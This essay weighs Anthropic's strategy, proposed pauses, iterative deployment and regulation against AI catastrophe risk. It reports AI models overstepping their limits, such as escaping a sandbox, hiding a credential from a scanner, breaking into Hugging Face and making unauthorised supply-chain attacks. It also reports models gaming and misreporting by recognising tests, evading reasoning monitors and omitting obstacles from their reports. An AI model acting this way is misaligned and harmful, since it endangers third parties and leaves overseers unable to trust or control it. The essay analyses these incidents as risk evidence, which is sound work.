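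OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has had a similar exception since April 2025. It applies when a competitor releases a high-risk system with weaker safeguards. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit OpenAI, but the company itself decides whether it has met them. A developer could follow the clause faithfully and still end up with weaker safeguards than it thought necessary a year earlier, because of one reckless competitor.

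A company that builds only because its rivals would be worse has trouble promising to stop while they continue. People who rely on such a promise can't easily tell whether the company keeps building because it sincerely thinks stopping would backfire or because it wants to stay in business. Anthropic also has more to lose than it did in 2023. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a warning in the company's prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Some critics of Anthropic think investors and suppliers of computing power will force any frontier developer to put profit first, however it started out.

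Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in protest against this kind of pressure. He was a researcher on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure under which researchers do it, though he didn't claim it was fake. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he didn't stand to profit from them by exaggerating how powerful the company's products were.

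His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence of how much risk Anthropic adds. Hubinger, who shares his fears, chose to stay. They could agree on every probability of extinction and still disagree about whether a careful company can stay careful under competition. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the leading companies since 2023. Such departures also leave fewer worried people inside, which could make the companies less careful.

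Many outsiders don't think Anthropic's argument excuses the risk it is taking. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* responds to Hubinger's statement that people at Anthropic "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Even a company that lowers the total risk still imposes part of it on people who never consented, which is Häggström's objection.

### Whether rivals copy the caution or the speed

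Amodei's main reply is that Anthropic changes what its rivals do. Other companies adopt Anthropic's published safety methods, or match its practices to compete for staff. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and says it doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

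Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy supports his claim. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published a similar one the following May. GovAI reports that these frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A company that trained no frontier models could probably have proposed the same rules, but it would have had a harder time showing that a working business could follow them. The example is limited, though, because Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause after these laws and policies had spread, and the rules that spread most widely concern assessment and disclosure.

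Amodei concedes that being ahead makes the strategy work better but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this concession is damaging. In his commentary on the November essay, he argues that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to race to the top, and that its idea of the top is still woefully inadequate. Amodei says in a footnote that a company can influence safety without being in first place, because the Race to the Top still works from behind, though less powerfully.

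That footnote matters because a company in second place might put less pressure on the leaders. Suppose the company in the example is content to follow and has only a 10% chance of ending up in front. It would match the 18.4% total of its more ambitious version if its presence brought the others' risk down to 19.3%, instead of pushing it up to 22%. Nobody has measured how much pressure a company puts on its rivals by being first, so it is hard to say which version does more good. But someone who accepts the footnote can't defend being at the very front just by saying that followers have no influence.

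Research access is a better reason to be near the front. *Core views* argued that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and Amodei now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into alignment. Outsiders can study such models too if companies let them in, and Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. As long as that is so, people who want to study the most advanced systems closely have reason to work for the companies that build them.

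Influence over laws is harder to assess. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs. "These are not enough," he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible." Anthropic also fought a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. Mowshowitz worries that such rules are easy to game, and notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy.

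Safety-focused companies have found it harder to get competitors to copy their restraint than their safety paperwork. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and didn't release it to the public, mainly so it could use the model for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the commercial race began anyway. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. This was a sacrifice for a company with investors, but withholding a model from customers doesn't stop its developer from using it to build the next one.

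### The call to slow down

By 2026 Anthropic was asking for AI development to slow down. In June it published *When AI builds itself*, about the growing share of its development work that AI does. As The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* explains, the company argued that pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. It wanted an agreement among several well-funded developers, with rules about what would start and end a pause. OpenAI replied that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments should make the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

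Employees of the companies took up the idea in July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. More than 1,100 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and several other Anthropic founders among the signatories, and quotes the company's endorsement. The letter, as quoted by AI Futures, asks the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development. It doesn't commit anyone to using these tools.

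On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei went further and called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was accepting the embedded evaluators, and he noted that some of the more useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support. Altman endorsed the call and said that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. According to Alberto, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Musk endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about a dangerous system inside a company.

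OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some model development on their own this autumn. Until then, a critic could fairly have said that the industry's leaders called for a slowdown but that none would slow down alone. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after one of them got unauthorised internet access. The company says the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident had prompted the delay.

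Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing small-scale research while it delays pretraining its next model, and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready in January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff from training and running models to work such as safety, and is moving more than 100 others. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days and let regulators block training when safeguards are inadequate.

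OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It argues for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. According to NDTV Profit, the company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI also wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

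Amodei's supporters can claim this shows the strategy is working. The head of a leading company asked for a slower race, and his main competitor agreed and matched one of his commitments. Both companies now ask for rules that would bind themselves. An outside critic calling for the same thing could not have postponed a training run or admitted evaluators. But OpenAI objected in June and agreed in September, after the Hugging Face attack, so its own accident may have done more to change its position than Anthropic's example did.

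Sceptics can point out that the delay is only six weeks, while Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier example of a pause by every developer, in which research halved the hazard ahead every six months, a year's pause cut a 75% risk to 37%. A six-week pause would cut it only to about 70%, and not all of Anthropic's rivals have stopped with it. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed in October. Anthropic released new models in September and November as usual. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

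Six weeks also matters in a race between companies a few months apart, and the transfer of staff may matter more than the dates. But if Anthropic could find well over a hundred people for this work in a few months, Coxon had a point when he called the earlier effort inadequate.

Amodei still opposes a full stop, and fear of rivals is only one of his reasons. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect the company to notice the danger in time, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Someone who builds only because others would build anyway should say yes. If Amodei would say no, his case for building depends less on his rivals than the usual account of Anthropic suggests, and more on his confidence that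 his company can build AI safely.

How much good Anthropic has done depends on what would have happened without it. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and other companies will struggle to catch up. If so, without Anthropic, OpenAI might have had a long enough lead to pause for many months and stay ahead. But it might not have chosen to, because it would also have had no competitor drawing away safety-minded staff and publishing stricter rules.

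## Iterative deployment and the belief that warnings come first

Clara chose to release AI systems step by step because she assumed that learning from small failures would halve the risk. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how AI systems fail and how developers respond.

### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) gives the best-known version of the argument. The company defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to deploy successively stronger systems and learn from running them, so that people could adjust while the stakes were still fairly low. It thought planning without that experience was very difficult, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Its stated aim was to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

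By 2025 OpenAI was explicitly basing the policy on the belief that AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that developers can then make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing the current one helps safety. It says that if AGI instead came in a sudden jump, developers could only practise for that moment, and should treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI says it reasoned this way when it held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

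Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He also thought it was subtly shifting towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This is a serious worry even for someone who believes in continuity, because small failures usually give ambiguous evidence, and a company that waits for proof will ignore most of them.

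Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. (Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is not the Prakash Narayanan who debated Shapira.) They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because businesses had to find uses for them and reorganise their work. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that an AI system will have to perform reliably in less critical jobs before people let it make consequential decisions, and that a system that misreads its instructions will fail in those jobs. They want governments to make society more resilient to AI failures, and they oppose restricting who may develop AI.

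OpenAI is less confident than Narayanan and Kapoor that change will stay slow. While arguing for step-by-step deployment in 2023, it wrote that AGI might speed up its own progress, and that it expected the final stages to go "pretty quickly" even after a slow start. On that forecast, the last steps would leave the least time for learning. OpenAI added that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical junctures, and promised to change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms began to outweigh the benefits.

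### Four conditions and a formula

Releasing in steps prevents a catastrophe only if four things happen:

- The fault causes a small failure before it causes a catastrophic one.
- Somebody notices the small failure and understands it.
- The developer acts on it in time.
- The repair still works on stronger systems.

Let p be the risk if nobody learned anything from failures. Let d be the chance that a non-fatal warning comes before the catastrophe, and a the chance that people understand the warning and act on it in time, with a repair that lasts. Then

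$$\text{residual risk} = p\,(1 - d\cdot a)$$

With probability d·a, a warning comes and gets a proper response, which prevents the catastrophe. Otherwise the risk is unchanged. The table shows the residual risk when p is 20%.

| Chance that a warning comes first (d) | a = 0.8 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| 0.6 | 10.4% | 14.0% | 17.6% |
| 0.3 | 15.2% | 17.0% | 18.8% |

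Belief in continuity justifies a high d, but even with d at 0.9 the risk is 16.4% if people usually respond badly. A value of 0.8 for a is also demanding, because noticing the failure, acting in time and finding a lasting repair must each succeed about 93% of the time. If each succeeds 79% of the time, a is about 0.5.

Warnings remove the same share of the risk, d·a, whatever p is. If a one-year coordinated pause would remove 60% of the risk, anyone who estimates d·a at less than 0.6 should think the pause safer than releasing in steps, whether they put p at 5% or 20%.

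The cost of delay doesn't necessarily change this. Suppose two people use the value formula and the costs that Clara shared with Anna and Ben, including half a year's delay for step-by-step release. The first has a p of 20%, a d of 0.9 and an a of 0.8, and scores step-by-step release at 0.882 and the pause at 0.855. The second has a p of 5%, a d of 0.3 and an a of 0.5, and scores release at 0.895 and the pause at 0.911. The first person therefore prefers to keep releasing AI, despite having a p four times as high, while the second prefers to pause for a year.

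The formula allows for only one warning. If there were three, each with an even chance of getting a proper response, a would rise from 0.5 to 0.875. But the responses are unlikely to be independent, because a company that ignored one warning under pressure from competitors will probably face the same pressure at the next. Releasing systems can also speed up competition, as the release of ChatGPT did, and so raise p. If p rose from 20% to 25%, with d at 0.9 and a at 0.8, the remaining risk would rise from 5.6% to 7%.

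### Why there might be no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can learn from an AI's failures only while it is too weak to defeat humanity. Once it could do so, its first decisive failure would kill the people who might have corrected it. Engineers would have to perfect their methods on weak systems and then rely on those methods, untested, with a strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. A capable misaligned system would also have a reason to behave well until it was sure it could win.

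This argument applies even if warnings are common, because repairs for small, well-understood failures could still stop working when they mattered. If a warning has a 90% chance of coming first and the resulting repair has a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe, a 20% risk falls only to 18.2%. OpenAI concedes part of this when it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

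Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that an AI system needs people to give it power, and that it has to earn their trust first. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a system could take power that nobody gave it. A system that can break into other computers doesn't need people to give it power, though the owners of those computers can improve their defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

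Even if warnings are useful, AI that does AI research could leave less time to act on them. Suppose developers need three months on average to understand and repair a fault, and that the chance of finishing within t months is 1 − e^(−t/3). If six months pass between the warning and the first system able to cause a catastrophe, they finish in time in 86% of cases. This falls to 63% if development goes twice as fast and 39% if it goes four times as fast. With a p of 20% and a d of 0.9, the residual risk in these three cases is 4.4%, 8.6% and 12.9% respectively. It would stay at 4.4% if AI sped up repairs as much as development, so the risk depends heavily on whether AI is as good at safety work as at making AI more capable.

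### The failures of 2026

One case from 2026 went almost exactly as the policy's defenders would hope. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company let a limited number of employees use. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on GitHub. In another task it split an access credential into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

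Existing tests had caught none of this. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it could reach on its machine, and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI also couldn't fully undo the GitHub post. It closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already copied the method and used it to set records.

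OpenAI published this account on 20 July, and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, according to its August technical report on the incident, it found that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, a break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI's statement about the safeguards may well have been true, because they protected employees' use of one model, whereas the attack came from agents taking a cybersecurity test. But what OpenAI had learned in one part of the company evidently hadn't prevented the break-in by agents in another.

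METR's August investigation of the attack found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined in. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. The failure was large by the standards of earlier years but small compared with a catastrophe, as continuity predicts.

The record on noticing failures is worse. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible a week after the attack had ended. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Neither delay seems to have caused great harm, but a more dangerous system could do a lot of harm in a week.

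Anthropic may also have been slow to recognise a warning that it had defined in advance. Its scaling policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development, and in its August risk report the company said it didn't believe its models had reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its investigation of Anthropic, reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thinks it has already done so.

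Companies did act once they noticed a failure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI postponed its largest planned run and, as Axios reported in August, stopped some of its training for two weeks. It also strengthened the isolation of its research systems, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. On 20 September, though, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter, as Press Trust of India reported, and queried an outside chatbot, which led to the wider pause described in the previous section. This record can support either optimism or pessimism, since the September failure was much smaller than July's and OpenAI stopped the run, but the agent escaped by a different route within weeks of the repairs.

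OpenAI's most encouraging decision was to abandon the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions. Reuters reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the fault before release and gave up revenue because of it, then released GPT-6.2 Astra instead seven weeks later.

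If these incidents count as the warning, d no longer matters and the residual risk is p(1 − a). For someone with a p of 20%, that is 4% if a is 0.8 and 10% if a is 0.5. But the incidents may warn of only one kind of disaster, in which agents pursue a task too aggressively. They don't show that a system deliberately hiding its goals would also reveal itself.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers try to find failures by testing models before release, but 80,000 Hours reported that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. This weakens the evidence from passed tests, which launch rules such as Bostrom's depend on.

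Two tests of Astra's tendency to overstep its instructions gave opposite results. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated cybersecurity evaluations with the filters that would normally block attacks turned off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol did, including supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

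One explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra not to repeat the kind of failure that had embarrassed the company, and that the training didn't carry over to AISI's scenarios. That would be a clear case of a repair that didn't last. Another is that Astra recognised the tests. This could distort the results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it detected that it was being evaluated, or attack freely because it detected that the target wasn't real. Finance.ua also reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

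OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less reassuring. The model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. It performed about as well on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

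Some evidence points the other way. Finance.ua reports that the earlier Astra evaded monitoring after OpenAI explicitly prompted it to, and that the company found no sign of concealment in the model's ordinary reasoning. Monitoring actual use, as OpenAI began doing for its long-running model, also depends less on tests. But it catches failures after they have begun, so it is most useful while failures are still small.

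### Whether progress is smooth

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that Epoch puts progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By this measure progress looks steady, and the four points between Sol and Astra represent three or four months of it. Yet the rate of unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations more than quadrupled between the two models, which shows that a dangerous behaviour can jump while abilities grow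 smoothly.

Other measurements suggest that progress is getting faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models that reason at length before answering.

More worryingly, METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 found that the company's models, including unreleased ones, have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, on Anthropic's version of the index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR believes most of the acceleration comes from AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which also quotes these figures. The result is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence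 the investigators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz says part of the change may come from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

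Progress can double in speed and still be continuous, so the important question is whether people can respond to one step before the next. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the danger that each new model arrives sooner than the last, leaving less time to verify it before it helps build its successor. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers perhaps ten times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. If such gains compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20% in 2023, now sees a "material risk" of one within 6 to 12 months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

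Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more measured conclusion from the same evidence. Davidson is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that this would lead to runaway progress. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold them back.

There is also evidence that AI is less capable in practice than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of real research tasks AI can complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts imply. OpenAI's agents now succeed at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is rapid improvement but far from full automation.

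AI has improved fastest at work such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AI speeds up development more than it speeds up the design of safety tests, the response to warnings under iterative deployment will fall behind development, as in the example where development went two or four times as fast.

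Smooth measurements are also a poor guide to what a new model will be able to do. In November OpenAI published how well its successive models predict text they haven't seen, and proposed this as a shared measure of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on it, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes most of the gain to later stages of training. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the graph. A developer who can't predict which abilities will come next can't be sure that a harmless failure will come before a fatal one. Someone can therefore accept that AI is improving smoothly on every published index and still give d a low value.

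## Whether a probability of a few percent justifies strict regulation

Someone who doubts that small failures will come before a fatal one may want developers to show that a system is safe before they train or release it. Strict regulation requires this without stopping development, so it might appeal to people who put the default risk at only a few percent and think a pause would be excessive. Whether a risk of that size justifies binding rules depends on how much of the risk the rules remove and what drawbacks they have.

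### What it is worth to remove a 1% risk

Economists who advise regulators put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025.

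If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that this is more than a year of American output per person, about $85,000. But the $100,000 protects all the years a person has left, and spread over two decades it comes to about 6% of output a year.

No rule would remove the whole risk, so the estimated benefit has to be reduced accordingly. Suppose strict regulation costs the United States $100 billion a year for ten years. A conservative calculation would count the full $1 trillion at the start and the benefit at the end of the decade, discounted by 7% a year. The benefit would then cover the cost if the rules cut the chance that everyone dies by about 0.06 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 3% without the rules, this is about one-fiftieth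 of the risk. If the rules also delayed an AI boom worth $10 trillion a year by three months, they would have to cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points, or about one-fifteenth of it.

Shulman and Thornley make a similar calculation for a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives. Even with a low value of $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, the benefit is $646 billion. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is closer to the truth.

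Most of that money would go to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, so the result is of little help in judging whether to license AI developers. But it does show that the ordinary accounting of American agencies, which gives no special weight to distant generations, can favour spending large sums to reduce risks of this size.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

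In Jones's model, an average person divides her income between consumption and measures against AI risk for about ten years. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and the survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. If she spends x, the risk is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha x}$$

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything to reduce it, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes it. She should spend until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival that dollar would buy.

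Jones sets δ₀, the risk without any spending, at 1% and φ, the share of it that spending can remove, at one half. He assumes spending a year's output would eliminate half of the removable risk, values a life at $10 million, and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

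| Assumption | Best spending, share of output per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | 0.56% |

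He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With the baseline assumptions but a risk of 0.1%, for example, optimal spending is zero.

Nobody knows how much spending a year's output would reduce the risk, so the effectiveness of spending is a guess. The paper also takes the development of AI as given, so it leaves out what would be lost by delaying it, unlike Jones's 2024 model, which weighs growth against the risk of extinction. Its argument therefore applies better to safety research than to a licensing law, which would slow developers down.

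Judith Chevalier, an economist who discussed the paper, accepts that society should invest much more against AI risk but doubts that the value of a statistical life predicts what governments will pay to prevent extinction. She tests this on asteroid defence in *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025). By her rough estimate, the United States has spent up to $3 billion on a programme that lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure she takes from Jones. Yet in a 2023 poll, only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence.

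Low spending on asteroids may only show that governments neglect rare disasters. But if $0.75 million were the right value, the trillion-dollar rules would have to remove about 0.77 percentage points of risk, or about a quarter of a 3% risk. The version that also delays the boom would have to remove about 90% of that 3% risk. A risk of a few percent would then justify cheaper rules, but probably not rules that delay the boom.

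### What regulators tolerate in other industries

Regulators of reactors and airliners have long had numerical targets for how much danger the public should bear. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) two goals, a neighbour's risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of her risk from all other accidents, and her risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of her risk from all other causes. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, by What is Nuclear, puts the first goal at 5 in 10 million a year for someone living within a mile of the plant. The goals are policy, not regulations, but in 1990 the commission told its staff to use them to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC 1998). For large airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration's certification guidance calls for any failure that could cause a catastrophe to have a probability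 of about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

A 3% chance of extinction over ten years is about 0.3% a year, or 6,000 times the nuclear goal. Even a 1% chance over a century is about 200 times the goal. Gaps this large support Carlsmith's view that AI developers should have to make at least as thorough a case for safety as reactor operators do.

The nuclear standard is too strict to apply literally to AI. A rule that removed 90% of a 3% risk would still leave it at 600 times the nuclear goal, so the standard would forbid AI development until somebody could demonstrate near-perfect safety. People who expect AI to cure most diseases would object that a town can get its electricity from another source, while they know of no other source for the cures. Engineers can also estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves. AI developers have nothing comparable, so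 a regulator could demand evidence from them but would struggle to enforce a numerical limit.

### Why a rule can pass where a pause fails

The value formula that scored Anna's options can also compare strict regulation with a pause. Suppose strict regulation delays AI by three months and removes 30% of the risk, while a three-year coordinated pause removes 60%, as Anna's treaty did. The other assumptions are the ones Anna, Ben and Clara shared, including a loss of 0.01 for each year of delay. The table shows, in hundredths, how much each policy changes the score compared with carrying on as now.

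| Default risk | Strict regulation | Three-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.03 | −2.44 |
| 3% | +0.60 | −1.31 |
| 5% | +1.16 | −0.18 |
| 10% | +2.57 | +2.64 |
| 20% | +5.39 | +8.28 |

The rule is worthwhile if the default risk is above about 0.9%, and the pause is worthwhile if it is above 5.3%. Above about 9.8%, the pause is better than the rule. So for someone who puts the risk at 3%, the rule is better than doing nothing, but the pause is worse. At 1%, the rule's advantage is so small that a fourth month of delay would cancel it.

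A short delay isn't enough to justify the rule. If the rule removed only a twentieth of the risk, it would cause a twelfth of the pause's delay and achieve a twelfth of its risk reduction, so it too would be worthwhile only if the default risk were above 5.3%. Someone who thinks audits are mostly paperwork should therefore need about as high a default risk to support them as to support a three-year pause.

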